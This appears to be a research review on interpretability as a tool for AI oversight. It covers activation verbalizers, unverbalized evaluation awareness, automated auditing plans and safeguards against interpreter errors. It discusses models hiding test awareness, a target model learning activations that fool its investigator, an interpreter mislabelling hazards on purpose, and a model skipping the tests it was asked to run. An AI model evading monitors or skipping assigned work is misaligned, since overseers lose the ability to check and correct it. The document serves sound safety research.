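Overseers may soon depend more on descriptions of activations. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team is prioritizing monitoring what models don't put into words, partly because newer models do more reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. As written reasoning becomes less informative, people lose a kind of evidence they can read without an interpreting model.

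A model may recognize that it is being tested without writing so. To measure this in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. The NLA described activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and the response counted as aware if a grading model decided that at least one description referred to a test. The share of aware responses exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic reports a share of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on its website.

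Counting a response on the strength of one description makes the measure sensitive to small errors. If the grading model wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, the share of responses with at least one false flag would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Two researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of this size. The low readings for ordinary conversations are reassuring, although evaluations contain more exam-like text that a grading model could misinterpret.

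The stronger evidence is that the readings moved as predicted under all three manipulations. They were higher on tests than in real use. They also changed in the expected direction on all six evaluations where the researchers steered the model both toward and away from awareness of a test. On all eleven evaluations whose prompts the researchers made more realistic, the readings were equal or lower, though several of these differences could be due to chance.

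These results concern a category that the researchers chose in advance and wrote into the grading model's instructions. The researchers found its boundary hard to draw. The description "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness of a test, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. The 26% may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark's format, as Šekrst and Geld's objection would suggest. A different boundary would have produced different figures from the same descriptions.

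On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's written responses did. This was partly because 50 random tokens from a long response rarely include the sentence where the model writes that it suspects a test. However, even the descriptions of tokens right next to such sentences didn't mention a test. The NLA missed a category that the researchers were looking for and that the model had just expressed in plain English. It would presumably miss an unfamiliar category at least as often.

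Researchers could also have a model sort the same descriptions into groups without telling it about evaluation awareness, then check which groups were much more common in tests or in real use. This might reveal a distinction missing from the rubric, provided the verbalizer's descriptions expressed it in some form.

### Plans to automate the whole investigation

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, January 2026) sets out a University of Oxford research agenda for automating nearly every step between a question about a model and a repair. For example, a doctor might ask why a medical model advised against surgery. An AI agent would propose hypotheses about the model's internals, find the relevant components, test the hypotheses and explain the result in medical terms. If the doctor objected that the patient's hair color should not have affected the advice,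 the agent would permanently change the model's weights and check the change. The doctor would ask the question and judge the answer, but AI would do all the interpretation in between.

The interpreting model in this plan, which Barez calls the investigator, is a verbalizer trained the same way as LatentQA's. In the hair-color example, the agent specifies that the question "Is hair color influencing the decision?" should get the answer "No", and training adjusts the target until the investigator outputs that answer. The agent then asks the same investigator the same question to confirm the repair. But the target could learn to produce activations that lead the investigator to output "No" while hair color still affects the decision in a way the investigator can't detect.

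Barez also plans checks that don't rely on the investigator. The system would run the repaired model on varied patients, look for damage to other abilities, and check whether the model now uses a substitute, such as date of birth in place of age. Given what researchers have found about scores and reconstruction, these behavioral checks should count for much more than the investigator's "No".

Translating findings for the expert creates another risk. In one of Barez's examples, a "numerical magnitude feature" becomes "patient age". A doctor will understand "patient age" better, but it is a stronger claim. The agenda proposes tests to expose errors of this kind. If a component might represent either age or medical risk, the system would compare healthy elderly patients with young patients who have many risk factors. The test works because someone has named both alternatives.

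Barez argues that training the investigator on known concepts makes its limits known too, so users can judge how far to trust it. This is an advantage over an explainer whose behavior nobody has studied. But a list of the concepts the investigator can detect doesn't help with a hazard that isn't on the list. To address this, Barez proposes testing it on models with planted faults, some of which it has to find without being told what to look for. Barez also warns that people may trust the investigator too much if they believe it catches every error.

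Medicine is a favorable setting for this plan because doctors have their own categories and know their patients, so they can often tell when an explanation doesn't fit. No one has comparable expertise in the motives of an advanced AI model, so a person overseeing one would have less to compare the explanation with.

Experience with automation so far fits this pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 find training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so people had defined the categories before the agents started. Chen and colleagues chose such failures partly because automated researchers' mistakes are more likely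 to go unnoticed when fallible human judgment decides whether a method works.

### What each safeguard would catch

| Safeguard | Would catch | Could miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter from another model family | Categories peculiar to one family | Mistakes that most models share | Extra runs, and time to investigate disagreements |
| Planted knowledge | An interpreter that can't report something known to be in the target | Hazards unlike the planted ones | Training altered versions of the target |
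| Matched false rivals | A score that can't separate "deception" from "fraud" | Errors for which nobody wrote a rival | Writing the rivals and establishing which is true |
| Interventions | Descriptions that predict the wrong behavior | Wrong descriptions that predict the same behavior | Many extra runs of the target |
| Human sampling | Labels that plainly don't fit the evidence | Rare errors and plausible ones | Expert time |

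Hossain and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate how much a second checker from another model family would help. In their study, leading models were wrong on about 11% of pairs and small open models on about 34%. Suppose the first checker is a leading model and an auditor investigates every case in which the second disagrees with it. By the formula for correlated errors, adjusted for unequal error rates, a second leading model from another company would catch about 52% of the first one's errors and disagree with it on 11% of cases. A small open model would catch about 57% but disagree on 35% of cases, mostly because of its own mistakes. The auditor would have three times as many cases to investigate for a slightly better chance of finding an error.

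Relying on consensus among explainers takes less work than investigating each disagreement, but it discards the dissenting labels that might reveal an imported category.

Researchers can often test an NLA on altered models without training a new one, by reusing one trained on the original model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to the verbalizer, which recovered the word for most of the altered models. The method did less well than the best alternatives at detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly much more widely. The hazards that auditors worry about are more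 like this diffuse change of character than like a single hidden word, so success with secret words probably overstates how well a verbalizer would do in an audit.

Planted knowledge could also give researchers known correct answers to check explanations against, which they lack for features in ordinary models. They could plant many different facts and motives in copies of a target model and measure how often an explainer, a scorer and a grading model all missed the same one. This would give direct evidence about the middle of the risk chain, at least for hazards that people can think of and plant.

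A matched rival is easy to write, but only once somebody suspects a particular error. Interventions can reveal errors that nobody suspected, but a failed intervention is hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced an activation in Opus 4.6 with one rebuilt from an edited description, the model's rhyme didn't change. The same procedure worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at a better layer. The first result alone could have led an auditor to reject a correct description.

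If 1% of an audit's labels contain a serious category error, a person would need to check about 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding one. At a minute each, this takes five hours, which is practical for any developer of large models. People should look at the passages before they see the label, and the sample should include features that every model in the chain considered harmless, since a missed hazard would be among them. An interpreting model could also mislabel a hazard on purpose, so people should draw the samples themselves.

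Some of these safeguards would be more likely than others to catch the model that skips unchecked steps. Explainers from several families might all label the feature "concise summaries", and a person who saw that the reports were short would probably accept the label. Planted knowledge would help only if someone had thought to plant this habit. An intervention has a better chance, because if researchers turned the feature up during a task with no length limit, the model might write a full report but skip the tests it had been asked to run. The label gives no reason to expect skipped tests, but researchers would notice them only if they compared the work with the instructions.
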